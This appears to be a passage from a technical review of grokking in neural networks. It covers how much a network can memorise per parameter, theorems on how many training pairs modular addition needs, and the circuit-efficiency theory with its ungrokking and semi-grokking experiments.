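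The main finding of Basareh and colleagues was that the width their transformers needed grew only as the logarithm of the number of facts. This is compatible with a fixed rate of storage, because the number of symbols grew along with the facts and each symbol has its own embedding. In the largest experiment, with 49,920 facts, the embeddings made up 99% of the weights. The storage rate, counting all the weights, levelled off at between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter. With the number of facts held at 9,216, cutting the number of symbols from 9,217 to 192 raised the required width from 6 to 45.

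Depth also helped much less than it can in theory. In the construction by Vardi and colleagues, the number of points a network of fixed width can memorise grows roughly as the square of its depth, so 16 times as many layers should allow about 256 times as many points. In transformers of width 8, going from one layer to 16 raised the maximum from about 730 facts to 4,850, less than seven times as many. The deeper networks used more of their training budget before they converged, so longer training might narrow the gap.

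These figures also depend on how well the experimenters tune the training. Basareh and colleagues trained for up to 40,000 passes and searched over settings such as weight decay and the learning-rate schedule. When they tuned only the learning rate and batch size, the number of weights outside the embeddings had to grow as about N^1.5. Song and Ye measured only 0.785 bits per parameter on small arithmetic transformers. The criteria also differ, since Basareh's group required every fact to be correct, while Morris's group also counted partial information.

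These rates vary, but all are far below the limit set by the weights' precision. In the range tested so far, a trained network that stores every answer separately needs a number of parameters roughly proportional to p² log p. This is an observation about training, and no theorem guarantees that it holds for larger tables or better training methods.

### Filling a network with text

Unlike random strings, ordinary text has patterns, so a network can predict part of it without memorising it. To separate memorisation from this kind of prediction, Morris and colleagues compared each trained network with a larger reference model that had learned from far more text. They counted a passage as memorised only to the extent that the network could compress it better than the reference model. The training data were 64-token passages from the web, with duplicates removed.

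As the amount of text increased, the number of memorised bits rose until the network was near its capacity and then fell. Loss on unseen text got worse as the dataset approached capacity and improved rapidly once it exceeded capacity, a pattern known as double descent. Morris and colleagues suggest that a network without room to store each passage separately has to share information between passages, which leads to generalisation. This is the most literal form of the parameter-count argument, but they present the explanation as a theory and didn't test it separately.

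They call the start of this generalisation "grokking", but it appears across separately trained networks as the dataset grows, whereas the delayed generalisation that Power and colleagues reported appears during a single training run.

Two further results suggest that the networks were no longer storing most passages. Networks trained on large datasets could complete some training passages word for word, but they completed passages they had never seen almost exactly as often. It also became difficult to tell from the loss alone whether a passage had been in the training data. Morris and colleagues fitted a formula to predict this difficulty from the ratio of capacity to dataset size, and tested it on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. For three dataset sizes, it predicted detection scores of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95, where 0.5 is guessing. The measured scores were 0.55, 0.71 and 0.96. Networks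 trained on more data than they could store still memorised some passages, mostly those with rare tokens. One 20-million-parameter model could reproduce a whole Japanese passage from a single token.

### Room to spare at p = 113

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a network that groks addition modulo 113 would need roughly 7,300 parameters to store the 26,000 bits of the usual training set.

The transformer that Nanda and colleagues used is much bigger, with a width of 128, four attention heads and 512 hidden units in its feed-forward layer.

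| Part of the network | Calculation | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings for 113 numbers and the equals sign | 114 × 128 | 14,592 |
| Attention | 4 × 128 × 128 | 65,536 |
| Feed-forward layer | 2 × 128 × 512 | 131,072 |
| Output | 128 × 113 | 14,464 |
| **Total** | | **225,664** |

Biases and position weights add about a thousand parameters. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the network can store about 812,000 bits, which is 31 times the training set and nine times the full table. Even at Song and Ye's much lower rate, it can store almost seven times the training set.

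Lack of capacity therefore can't explain why this network generalises. It can't explain the timing either, since the parameter count is the same at the start of training and 10,000 epochs later. For the parameter-count argument to work here, storing answers must have a disadvantage long before the network is full, such as requiring a larger weight norm.

The calculation is less clear for larger tables. At p = 401, where the networks of Nanda and colleagues generalised immediately, 30% of the table contains about 417,000 bits. A transformer of the same design has about 299,000 weights at that modulus, because it needs more embeddings and outputs. At 3.6 bits per parameter it could store the training set two and a half times over, but at 0.785 it could store only a little more than half. Whether those networks could have memorised their training answers depends on which rate applies, and a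 random-label control at p = 401 would test this directly.

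## How many examples each solution needs as the modulus grows

A network with enough parameters to represent the rule still has to learn it from the training pairs, and if there are too few pairs, many other functions also fit them. Gromov suggested calculating the smallest training fraction from which a network generalises, and using it to measure how complex an operation is. Several theorems now provide part of this calculation for modular addition. They concern the number of examples rather than the number of weights, and for one kind of learner that number is again proportional to p².

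The minimum for any learner is much lower. If the 113 symbols can stand for the numbers in any order, singling out one of the possible addition tables takes about 606 bits, and each training answer supplies at most 6.82 bits. So no learner can get all of these tables right from fewer than 89 pairs, or 0.7% of the table.

### Learning with fixed features

A kernel method starts by choosing a function K(x, x′) that measures how similar two inputs are. It makes this choice before it sees any data. Its output for a new input x is then a weighted sum of the similarities between x and the n training inputs:

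$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i K(x, x_i)$$

Training sets only the weights λ_i.

A neural network behaves in much the same way while its weights are close to their starting values. A small change in the weights changes each output roughly in proportion to its gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to each weight. As long as the gradients barely change, the network acts as a kernel method in which two inputs are similar if their gradients are. In this kernel regime, the network reweights the features given by its random starting weights and learns no new ones.

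The other property that matters is permutation equivariance, which means that the learner treats all symbols alike. If you shuffle the symbols for the first number, the second number and the answer, then train on the shuffled examples, the learner makes the same predictions as before, shuffled in the same way. A two-layer network has this property if it uses one-hot inputs and independent random starting weights, whether you train it with gradient descent or the more elaborate optimiser Adam.

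In *Why Do You Grok?*, Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024) prove that a kernel method with this symmetry needs to train on a constant fraction of the table. For some constant C > 0, a method trained on fewer than Cp² pairs has an expected squared loss over the whole table at least half that of always predicting zero.

Shuffling makes no difference to the learner, so its expected loss on the real addition table equals its average loss over all the shuffled tables. A kernel method has to handle all of these tables with functions fixed in advance.

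To see how few functions that is, write a table as a list of p³ entries, one for each combination of a, b and c, with a 1 where c is the right answer and a 0 elsewhere. Each training pair gives the kernel method p functions to combine, one for each answer, so n pairs let it reach at most np of the p³ dimensions. The shuffled tables have a small part in common, which a flat guess of 1/p for every answer captures. The rest of their variation is spread almost evenly over the p³ dimensions, so np of them capture a share of only about n/p². The expected loss, divided by that of the zero predictor, is therefore at least

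$$1 - \frac{1}{p} - \frac{n}{p^2}\,e^{2/(p-1)}$$

For the usual 3,831 training pairs at p = 113, this comes to 0.686. A lookup table that stores those pairs and gives every answer a score of 1/p on all other pairs has a relative loss of 0.694. By this measure, a network in the kernel regime can do only slightly better than this lookup table.

A network can get every sum right and still have a high squared loss. For example, if it gives the right answer a score of 0.01 and every other answer 0, its loss is 98% of the zero predictor's. Mohamadi and colleagues leave open whether a similar bound holds for the error rate. They also point out that AdamW, the version of Adam with weight decay that most grokking experiments use, is not known to behave like a kernel method early in training, the way gradient descent does.

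Fitting the training set is easier. In a variant of the task, each example is a triple (a, b, c) and the network only classifies c as right or wrong. A squaring network in the kernel regime can fit any consistent set of answers if its weights outnumber the examples by a large enough factor, which grows only logarithmically. With fewer weights than examples, it can't fit every such set.

The lower bound depends on the kernel method's similarity function being fixed before any data is used. *Emergence in Non-Neural Models* reports grokking on modular arithmetic in Recursive Feature Machines, which learn features from the data but are not neural networks. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, trained networks on addition modulo 31 and repeatedly saved snapshots of the hidden features. They fitted a new output layer to each snapshot by ridge regression, a kernel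 method, using only the training pairs. The refitted layer reached 90% accuracy on unseen pairs more than 3,000 updates before the network itself did. A kernel method can therefore generalise well once earlier training has shaped the features.

### Fewer examples with bounded weights

When training changes the features, far fewer pairs can be enough. The second main theorem of Mohamadi and colleagues covers two-layer networks with h squaring units, where h is at least 8p and at most a constant multiple of p. The network has to get every training pair right by a wide lead. If you scale its weights so that the largest is 1, the right answer must lead by at least a constant multiple of p. With high probability over the choice of n training pairs, every network that meets these conditions has an error rate over the whole table of at most order

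$$\sqrt{\frac{p^{5/3}}{n}}$$

up to logarithmic factors. A training set somewhat larger than p^(5/3) is therefore enough. As a share of the table this is p^(−1/3), which halves each time p becomes eight times larger.

Mohamadi and colleagues build such a network by hand, using eight squaring units for each of p frequencies. No weight is above 1, and the output for the correct answer is p higher than the next-highest output. The network has 24p² weights, six times as many as the lookup network with one unit per input pair, so small size is not the reason it needs fewer examples.

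In the proof, the number of examples needed depends on the number of weights but grows more slowly. The proof adds random noise to every weight and finds how much noise the network can tolerate without changing its answers. The more noise a weight tolerates, the less precisely the training data have to determine it. The number of examples needed is roughly the number of weights divided by the variance of the tolerable noise. With about p² weights and a variance of order p^(1/3), the number of examples is of order p^(5/3).

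The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find such weights. But in experiments with p from 113 to 433, gradient descent with a tiny penalty on the largest weight found networks that generalised, and their largest weight did not grow with p.

### Where a parameter count sets the number of examples

Huang and Li derive a bound directly from the parameter count using the Natarajan dimension, which measures how much a type of network can memorise. Suppose each input in a set is given two candidate answers. The set qualifies if, for every way of choosing one answer per input, some setting of the network's weights produces those answers. The Natarajan dimension is the size of the largest set that qualifies.

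On a set like this, the answers to some inputs don't restrict the answers to the others, so a network that fits part of the set can still be wrong on the rest. But once the number of training examples is well above the Natarajan dimension, with high probability every setting of the weights that fits them has a low error rate on new examples.

For a two-layer network, the dimension is at most about the number of weights, W. The network's answer to an input can change only when the difference between two of its scores changes sign. Over N inputs, the number of sign patterns that W weights can produce grows roughly as N^W. Producing every combination of choices takes 2^N patterns, so N can't be much larger than W. A network with d hidden units has 2dp weights here, so on the order of dp examples are enough, up to logarithmic factors. This holds for ReLU, squaring and sine units.

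The count works because the inputs are small whole numbers. If the inputs were unlimited, a single sine unit could split arbitrarily large sets in every possible way by using more and more digits of one weight. The count would also fail for deep networks, since those built by Vardi and colleagues memorise about W² examples with W weights.

The smallest sine network that adds modulo p has two hidden units, so d is 2 and the bound is of order p. A sine network of constant width that fits order p examples, times logarithmic factors, will therefore also generalise, whatever the training method. Huang and Li prove that a learner that treats all answer symbols alike needs at least order p examples, which nearly matches this bound. Such a learner cannot distinguish between two answers that never appeared in training.

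The theorem assumes that training fits the examples, which is harder for very narrow networks. In the experiments, narrowing the network without changing the training set improved test accuracy, as long as the network stayed wide enough to train. Sine networks also needed less data than ReLU networks of the same shape.

This parameter count is of little use for wide networks. If d is proportional to p, the bound is of order p², which is the size of the whole table. Huang and Li also have a bound for wide sine networks that depends on the lead of the right answer instead of the width. It gives an error rate of order p/√n, so it is informative only when n is above p², but the table for sums of two numbers has at most p² pairs.

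### Learning waves from a table with gaps

Yuandong Tian (2025), in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, asks how many pairs the hidden units need in order to learn the right features. In his analysis of two-layer networks, the output layer first fits the training answers using random hidden features. The hidden units then start to learn, at first independently of each other. Each one adjusts its weights w to increase

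$$\mathcal{E}(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \tilde{Y}^{\top}\sigma(Xw)\rVert^2$$

where X holds the training inputs, σ is the unit's activation function and Ỹ holds the correct answers with their average subtracted. This "energy" is high when the unit's output goes up and down with particular answers.

Tian proves that every peak of the energy is a wave with a single frequency when p is odd, the network uses squaring units, and the training data include the full addition table. If pairs are missing from the table, the peaks may shift or vanish, but about p log p randomly chosen pairs are enough, with high probability, for the wave peaks to remain. If all the training pairs have the same answer, only memorising peaks remain, and with squaring units each one responds to a single pair.

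Tian tested the p log p prediction on networks with 2,048 hidden units, averaging over 20 repetitions. The training fraction at which the networks began to generalise fell as the modulus grew, closely following the predicted curve, (log p)/p. The theorem covers only the peaks for individual units, so it doesn't guarantee that the whole network will reach them.

Near the boundary, wave peaks and memorising peaks can coexist, and the learning rate (the size of each training step) can determine which the network reaches. For moduli 23, 71 and 127, Tian found that smaller learning rates led to generalising solutions more often in this region. In one comparison with modulus 127 and 3,225 training pairs (20% of the table), the network learned waves and generalised at learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002, but memorised and reached a much higher energy at 0.005.

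According to Tian, small steps keep a unit near the wave peak it is already climbing, while large steps can carry it to a higher, memorising peak. All three cases had the same modulus and number of training pairs, so near the boundary the number of examples alone can't determine the outcome.

### A falling share of the table

The parameter-count argument makes a similar prediction. Suppose that storing one training pair takes s weights and that the rule takes r weights per symbol, or rp in total. Storing n pairs takes more weights than the rule once ns > rp, which is the same as

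$$\frac{n}{p^2} > \frac{r}{s}\cdot\frac{1}{p}$$

The training fraction needed should therefore fall as 1/p, or as (log p)/p if the number of frequencies the rule uses is proportional to log p. The theorems imply different rates of decline. The last column compares the predicted fraction at p = 401 with the fraction at p = 113.

| Learner | Training pairs | Share of the table | p = 401 relative to p = 113 |
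|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation-equivariant kernel method | at least order p² | constant | 1 |
| Squaring network with bounded weights and a wide lead | p^(5/3) is enough | p^(−1/3) | 0.66 |
| Hidden units that learn waves | p log p is enough | (log p)/p | 0.36 |
| Sine network of constant width | p is enough, and necessary | 1/p | 0.28 |

Judging by the training fractions that did and didn't work, the number of pairs that the transformers of Nanda and colleagues needed grew by a factor of 4.2 to 12.6 between p = 113 and p = 401. Growth proportional to p would give a factor of 3.5, which is too small. Growth as p log p would give 4.5, just inside the range, and p^(5/3) would give 8.3. The share of all pairs needed does fall as p grows, but in these transformers it probably falls more slowly than 1/p. This is weak evidence about the exact rate, because there were only a few networks at each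 fraction and those that learned slowly were counted as failures.

Mohamadi and colleagues trained two-layer networks for moduli from 113 to 613, on training sets ranging from 2p^1.5 to 2p^(5/3) pairs. The largest training set covers 41% of the table at p = 113 and 24% at p = 613. They take the results as support for the p^(5/3) estimate, but the ratio of p^(5/3) to p^1.5 grows by only a third over this range of moduli, so the two growth rates are hard to distinguish in this experiment.

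The predictions differ more for small tables. If the boundary is near 20% at p = 127, the (log p)/p curve predicts about 31% at p = 71 and 71% at p = 23, while p^(−1/3) predicts 24% and 35%. Tian's two-layer networks followed the steeper (log p)/p curve. The rate may therefore depend on the type of network and how it is trained, but in both sets of experiments the share of the table needed to generalise fell as p grew, rather than staying fixed.

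The grokking delay offers indirect evidence. If a network needs a smaller share of the examples in a larger table, the same training fraction exceeds that requirement by a wider margin, and the network should generalise sooner. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) reports that the delay fell from 2,086 steps at p = 53 to 585 at p = 127. In *Emergence via Phase Transitions* (2026), test accuracy when the network had just fitted its training set was about 38% for moduli from 23 to 41, and about 76% at p = 97.

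One measurement goes against the parameter-count argument. In the first of these experiments, the squared weight norm at the point of memorisation fell from 5,366 to 3,207 as p rose, although the table became almost six times larger. If the networks were storing every answer separately, the norm should have risen. At larger moduli they may have already learned part of the rule by the time they fitted the training set, since test accuracy at p = 97 was 76%. If so, the measured norm isn't the norm needed for pure memorising.

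## Experiments that vary the amount of training data

Nanda and colleagues argue that memorising becomes more complex as the training set grows and generalising does not, so past some number of examples generalising is the simpler solution. This argument depends on a measure of complexity, and parameter count doesn't work at p = 113, where the standard transformer has more than enough parameters for either solution. The weight norm is a better measure, because each stored answer adds to it even when most of the network's capacity is unused, and because weight decay acts on it directly.

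Nanda and colleagues compare the memorising and generalising solutions at the same training loss. The comparison would mean little otherwise, since any solution can have small weights if its logits are small. With weight decay, training settles where the gain from larger logits balances the penalty on larger weights. If the generalising solution needs a smaller weight norm to reach the same loss, training should settle at a slightly lower loss. In their experiments, training loss did end up lower after the networks generalised.

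The hand-built networks from earlier show such a crossing. In the lookup network with one unit per pair, giving every stored answer a probability of 90% adds about 24 to the squared norm for each pair, so the norm grows with the square root of the number of pairs. The sine network with two frequencies needs a norm of about 325 regardless of the number of training pairs. The two norms are equal at roughly 4,400 pairs, or 35% of the table. This point is only an illustration, because a better design for either network would move it. But weight decay penalises the squared norm, and at a fixed training fraction the lookup network's penalty grows roughly as p², as the parameter count does.

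In the online discussion *Grokking, memorization, and generalization*, the researchers Kaarel and Dmitry attribute the difference to reuse. A generalising solution uses the same weights to raise the correct logit on many examples, whereas much of the norm in a collection of memorised answers helps with only one example at a time.

### Logits per unit of norm

Varma and colleagues developed the crossing argument into a theory with testable predictions. They use "circuit" to mean any internal mechanism that maps inputs to logits. A network can contain both a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit, whose logits add together. One circuit is more efficient than another if it needs less weight norm to produce logits of the same size.

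Even when training accuracy is perfect, further training can lower the sum of the loss and the weight penalty by strengthening the more efficient circuit and weakening the other.

According to Varma and colleagues, grokking occurs if a network has both a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit available, and the generalising circuit is more efficient but learned more slowly. The network then memorises first and later shifts its norm to the generalising circuit.

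They tested whether these ingredients are enough with a simulation in which both circuits are fixed tables, and training adjusts only how strongly each one counts:

$$o(x) = w_G\,o_G(x) + w_M\,o_M(x)$$

On a training pair, both tables give 1 to the correct answer and 0 to the other 112. On a test pair, the generalising table does the same, but the memorising table gives its 1 to a wrong answer. Leaving out weight decay, the losses are

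$$L_{\text{train}} = \log\big(1 + 112\,e^{-(w_G+w_M)}\big), \qquad L_{\text{test}} = \log\big(1 + 111\,e^{-w_G} + e^{\,w_M-w_G}\big)$$

The training loss depends only on the sum of the two weights, so training can favour one circuit over the other only because their norms differ. A circuit with weight w has norm w^(1/κ)P, where P is its norm at weight 1. This formula is based on a ReLU network with κ layers and no biases, in which multiplying every parameter by c multiplies the outputs by c^κ.

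To control the speed of learning, Varma and colleagues made each weight the product of two factors. The gradient on one factor is proportional to the other, so a circuit grows slowly if its second factor starts near zero. The first factor starts at zero for both circuits. Varma and colleagues used these settings, with κ = 1.2:

| Version | P, generalising | P, memorising | Second factor at the start, generalising | Second factor at the start, memorising | Result |
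|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three ingredients | 1 | 2 | 0.005 | 1 | Grokking |
| Generalising circuit less efficient | 4 | 2 | 0.005 | 1 | Test loss stays high |
| Equal speed of learning | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Immediate generalisation |

With all three ingredients, the generalising circuit hardly grew before about step 2,500. It then took over from the memorising circuit, and the total norm fell. Without the generalising circuit, only the memorising table would remain and test loss could never fall, as in a random-label control.

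The simulation shows that the ingredients are sufficient in a system built to have them. Varma and colleagues don't offer it as a quantitative model of real networks, in which a circuit has to form before training can strengthen it.

### The critical dataset size

The generalising circuit should be more efficient on large training sets because its efficiency doesn't fall as examples are added. It already predicts the answer to a new example, so its weights don't have to change. A memorising circuit needs extra norm to fit nearly every new example, so it becomes less efficient as the training set grows. For a training set of only four examples, memorising should take less norm. The critical dataset size is the number of examples at which the two circuits need equal norm to produce the same logits.

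The modulus p limits the training set to p² pairs. Varma and colleagues note that when there are few possible inputs, even all of them may be too few to favour the rule. At a fixed training fraction, the number of examples grows as p², so raising the modulus eventually takes the training set past the critical size, provided that the critical size grows more slowly than p². Small moduli can still be large enough. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), all ten runs of a network with about 12,000 parameters grokked addition modulo 10 with a weight decay of 0.1.

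The theory also predicts that the critical size doesn't depend on the strength of weight decay. Doubling the strength doubles the penalty on both circuits, so the one with the smaller norm still has the smaller penalty. But stronger decay also lowers the logits at which training settles, so the prediction assumes that the same circuit is more efficient at every logit size. This holds in the simulation because both norms grow by the same factor as the logits grow, but it might not hold in a real network. Either way, weight decay can change how long grokking takes.

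### Measuring the two circuits separately

Varma and colleagues tested the theory on addition modulo 113, using one-layer transformers with the same layer sizes that Nanda and colleagues used. They first measured how much norm each circuit needs by training networks that contained only that circuit.

To study memorisation, they used networks trained on random labels as controls and attributed the whole norm to memorisation. To study generalisation, they trained networks on large training sets and checked that the logits came almost entirely from the rule. The rule's logits are sums of the waves cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p). For p = 113, there are 56 different waves, while the full list of a network's logits has 113³ entries, or about 1.44 million. They required these 56 waves to account for more than 95% of the norm of the full list.

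They then varied the number of examples, the weight decay and the random starting weights, and compared networks whose correct logits were about the same size. As predicted, the norm rose with the number of examples in the random-label networks and stayed flat in the generalising networks.

Nanda and colleagues' frequency counts agree with the flat line. They list between two and five main frequencies for networks trained on 40% to 90% of the table, with no upward trend as the data increased. They list only one network for each fraction, but if the rule became more complex with more examples, the counts should have increased somewhat.

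Random labels may overstate how much a network must store to memorise the real table, but only slightly when the training set is small. On the real table, a memorising network could store a + b and b + a as one answer, which it can't do with random labels. With 10% of the table, only about one training pair in ten also has its mirror image in the set, so sharing answers would cut the number stored by about 5%.

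A bigger complication is the variation between random seeds, the numbers that determine a network's starting weights. Among networks with similar logits, the memorising ones had a much wider range of norms than the generalising ones, and the most efficient memorisers had smaller norms than some generalising networks. In the generalising networks, the variation even hid the link between larger norms and larger logits, which appeared only among runs with the same seed and the same number of examples.

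Varma and colleagues suspect that a network's starting weights determine which of many possible circuits it learns. Circuits that implement the rule might differ in their frequencies. Nanda and colleagues trained five standard networks that differed only in their seeds, but these ended up with three, four or five main frequencies. A single critical dataset size is therefore an average over circuits, and an individual network's critical size can be well above or below it.

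### Taking data away

The most surprising prediction is that a network that has already generalised should switch to memorising if it is trained further on a dataset below the critical size. Memorising so few examples requires a smaller parameter norm than keeping the rule, so stored answers should replace the rule and test accuracy should fall sharply. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking.

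Errors on the training set can't cause ungrokking, because a network that has learned the rule already gets every remaining pair right. Ungrokking also differs from ordinary catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill while it trains on new material. In ungrokking, the experimenter only removes examples.

They trained networks on all 12,769 pairs until they reached 100% accuracy, then continued training them on a small subset. One set of runs used seven subset sizes from 390 to 1,494 pairs, or 3% to 12% of the table, with ten seeds for each. With small subsets, test accuracy fell to near zero while training accuracy stayed perfect. With larger subsets, the networks kept the rule. At sizes in between, some runs ended with intermediate test accuracy, such as about 70% with 800 to 1,000 pairs.

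They also separated the logits into the part made of the 56 waves and the remainder, which they attributed to memorising. As the subset grew, the ratio of the wave part to the remainder rose steadily, over six orders of magnitude. The exact ratios are unreliable because both circuits raise the correct logit on training pairs, so the method counts some memorising as part of the rule. It also assumes the network contains only these two kinds of circuit.

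Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment at several strengths of weight decay, and the curves of test accuracy against subset size almost coincided. They then trained networks on other modular operations and on tables for combining permutations. Many of these networks also ungrokked, and on most tasks changing the weight decay did not change the subset size at which the transition occurred.

An earlier result from Nanda and colleagues seems to conflict with this. At p = 53, their networks generalised only with five times the usual weight decay. They guessed that memorising such a small table requires only a small weight norm, so a stronger penalty is needed to make the network switch to the rule. According to Varma and colleagues' theory, a stronger penalty can speed up the switch but can't change which circuit is more efficient. The two results are compatible if the networks with ordinary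 weight decay just needed more training time. This could be tested by taking a network that generalised under strong decay and training it further on the same pairs with the usual decay. If it kept the rule, slow training would be the more likely explanation.

*A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found that networks trained from scratch on addition modulo 97 grokked only within a narrow range of weight decay strengths. Both too little and too much weight decay prevented generalisation.

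Ungrokking also helps to distinguish the theory from competing ones. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) derives a critical dataset size without comparing norms. It treats training as movement between possible solutions on a graph. Removing examples removes links, and below a critical number D_c no path leads from memorising to generalising. Above it, the time to grok is proportional to 1/(D − D_c), where D is the number of examples, so the delay becomes extremely long near the threshold. This offers an explanation for long delays with little data, which Varma and colleagues list as an open puzzle for their own theory. But a missing path does not obviously explain why a network that already generalises would stop doing so.

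Varma and colleagues knew of no other explanation of grokking that had correctly predicted such surprising results. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still presents ungrokking and partial generalisation as confirmed predictions of the theory.

### Generalising halfway

When the two circuits are almost equally efficient, the network might end up with one of them, or it might keep a mixture and get only some of the test pairs right. Varma and colleagues call a late rise to middling test accuracy "semi-grokking".

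In the formula from the simulation, the outcome depends on κ. The penalty on a circuit with weight w grows as w^(2/κ). If κ is 2 or more, the lowest total comes from putting all the weight on the more efficient circuit. If κ is below 2, a split is better, and the best weights satisfy

$$w \propto P^{-\frac{2\kappa}{2-\kappa}}$$

With κ = 1.2 and norms of 1 and 2, the generalising circuit gets eight times as much weight as the memorising one, and with equal norms they get the same. Taken literally, the formula would predict that one circuit gets all the weight in a transformer, because even a single-layer transformer multiplies more than two weight matrices in a row. But the formula assumes that the two circuits produce identical logits on every training pair, and in a real network they don't. Varma and colleagues made no firm prediction about what would happen and ran the experiment to find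 out.

The researchers trained ten networks from scratch at each of 20 training-set sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs. They chose sizes slightly above their estimate of the critical size because networks take too long to generalise with less data. They hoped that variation between seeds would still give some networks evenly matched circuits.

At least six of the 200 runs had clearly semi-grokked by the end, and in one example test accuracy settled at 83%. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalising fully. One network with 1,532 training pairs reached 55% test accuracy after about 8 million epochs and stayed there for another 10 million. Its weight norm then dropped suddenly and its accuracy rose to 100%. Varma and colleagues suspect it had found a more efficient version of the rule.

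Semi-grokking supports the theory less strongly than ungrokking does. The theory allowed for either a mixture or a single winner, and clear cases made up only 3% of the runs. Varma and colleagues also expect that many of the semi-grokked networks would have generalised fully with more training. If so, middling accuracy would often be a stage in a slow transition rather than a lasting balance. The middling results after ungrokking are better evidence that a mixture can last.

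### One threshold or several

The two experiments give different critical sizes. A network trained from scratch on about 2,000 pairs semi-grokked to about 70% accuracy, while ungrokking runs reached the same accuracy with 800 to 1,000 pairs. If the efficiency of the two solutions alone determined the outcome, the starting point shouldn't matter.

Varma and colleagues conclude that the critical dataset size is an oversimplified concept, because the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits a network finds. At the end of these runs, networks that began with the rule always had a lower training loss than networks that began with random weights. Training from scratch had therefore missed better solutions, so grokking can require much more data than the amount at which the rule becomes more efficient.

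Short experiments can exaggerate the threshold further. The networks of Nanda and colleagues failed to generalise within 40,000 epochs on 20% of the modulo-113 table, or about 2,554 pairs. Varma and colleagues used fewer pairs than that in all 200 of their semi-grokking runs, and many of those networks generalised after millions of epochs. The 20% result is therefore evidence only about training runs of about 40,000 epochs. The p = 401 networks that did not generalise from 5% or 10% of their table might also have generalised with longer training.

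### When the delay disappears

Nanda and colleagues' networks generalised immediately when trained on at least 60% of the table, or about 7,660 pairs. Efficiency can explain why networks eventually use the rule, but it can't alone explain the lack of delay. The delay disappears only if learning the rule takes no longer than memorising the answers.

In their training curves, networks fitted the training set at about the same rate whatever the training fraction, but they generalised sooner as the fraction rose. This suggests that more data speeds up learning of the rule, as well as making memorisation less efficient. The theory of Varma and colleagues takes the speed of learning as given, and they list the slow development of generalising circuits as an open question.

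Nanda and colleagues also trained a transformer on unlimited data, drawing new random pairs of five-digit numbers for it to add at every step. There are 10 billion possible pairs, so almost none came up twice and a stored answer was almost never useful again. Training and test loss fell together. With only 700 training sums, a transformer of the same design grokked. Two other tasks showed the same contrast between fresh data and 512 fixed examples. In one, the model continued a repeated stretch of a random sequence. In the other, it picked out the only token with a value of 10 or more from a sequence.

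Nanda chose 700 training examples by searching by hand for the crossing between memorising and generalising. That is a tiny share of the possible sums, far less than the 30% used in the standard modulo-113 experiment, so the crossing seems to depend on the number of examples and not directly on the share of the table. Writing the numbers as digits also helps, because ten digit symbols are much easier to learn than 100,000 separate symbols, one for each number.

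### When more data slows learning

Past the point where a network can generalise, more data doesn't always make it generalise faster. So, Lee and No (2026), in *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization*, found an intermediate dataset size at which transformers learned in the fewest updates. Their main task was to fill in a table of scores for aligning two strings of letters, a standard calculation in genetics. Each string has five letters chosen from A, C, G and T, and the output is a 6 by 6 table with the rule

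$$M_{i,j} = \max\{M_{i-1,j-1} + s,\; M_{i-1,j} - 5,\; M_{i,j-1} - 5\}$$

where s is 5 if letter i of one string matches letter j of the other, and −4 if it doesn't. There are 1,048,576 possible pairs of strings. So and colleagues trained on ten dataset sizes from 200 to 100,000, usually with five runs at each. Every run had at most 50,000 updates of 160 examples, and they recorded when it first got at least 98% of unseen tables completely right.

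The average number of updates needed to reach the threshold was lowest at an intermediate dataset size and rose again for the largest datasets. The same pattern appeared in networks with three to six layers. Three-digit multiplication, with up to 500,000 examples, showed no comparable slowdown, so the effect depends on the task. The averages leave out runs that never reached the threshold.

The slowdown depends on measuring training in updates rather than passes through the dataset. The full training budget covers the smallest dataset 40,000 times but the largest only 80 times, and larger datasets needed fewer passes. In the modular experiments of Nanda and Varma, each update uses the entire training set, so an update is a pass. The slowdown therefore doesn't contradict the crossing argument, which is about the solution training ends up with, not the number of updates it takes.

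To track memorisation, So and colleagues attached four random bits to each answer. No rule can predict these bits, so the network has to memorise them. With small datasets, networks learned the score tables and the bits at a similar pace, and kept getting unseen tables wrong. With large datasets, they learned the much longer tables before the four bits, and the bits took longer to learn as the number of examples grew. This also suggests that memorising becomes harder with more data, as measured by training time instead of weight norm.

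The experiment also shows that memorising and generalising can overlap. Early on, training accuracy on the tables was roughly the sum of accuracy on unseen tables and accuracy on the random bits, which suggests that a partly learned rule was already helping to fit the training set. Near the dataset size at which networks began to generalise, adding examples could shorten the time needed to fit the training set, whereas pure storage would be expected to take longer with more examples.

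So and colleagues attribute the slowdown partly to accidental hints in small datasets. They studied this in Rule 90, a system in which each new bit is 1 exactly when the bits to its left and right differ. Neither neighbour alone gives any information about the new bit. In a small random sample, though, chance imbalances make one neighbour slightly informative, which can help a network start learning. These hints weaken as the sample grows.

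They tested the explanation by choosing 2,000 examples so that no single neighbour was informative in the first step. Networks took longer on average to fit this set than an ordinary random one. In another test, they added hints by training on rows of 20 bits with 13 to 15 ones. With larger datasets, these networks learned to handle ordinary rows in far fewer updates. Both changes also altered other properties of the data, so the tests don't completely isolate the effect of the hints. A similar effect is possible in modular addition, where one input alone also gives no information about the answer, but So and colleagues didn't train on modular tables.

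### The reliance on weight decay

Varma and colleagues regard their theory's dependence on weight decay as its biggest limitation. Without weight decay, training does not explicitly penalise a larger norm, so efficiency does not explain why one circuit would replace another. Yet some networks grok without weight decay, as in the million-step division run.

They reply that the theory is incomplete but not wrong. Gradient descent may itself tend towards the more efficient circuit, and the speed of the switch would then depend on both this tendency and weight decay. This would explain why grokking slows down as weight decay gets weaker but still happens without it. Kaarel and Dmitry mention one possible source of the tendency, which is that a network that starts with small weights is closer to small-norm solutions and reaches them in fewer steps.

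The reply is plausible, but an unspecified second effect makes the theory harder to disprove. Repeating the ungrokking experiment without weight decay would be a useful test. If networks still lost the rule at about the same number of examples, something other than weight decay would have to be pushing them towards efficient circuits.

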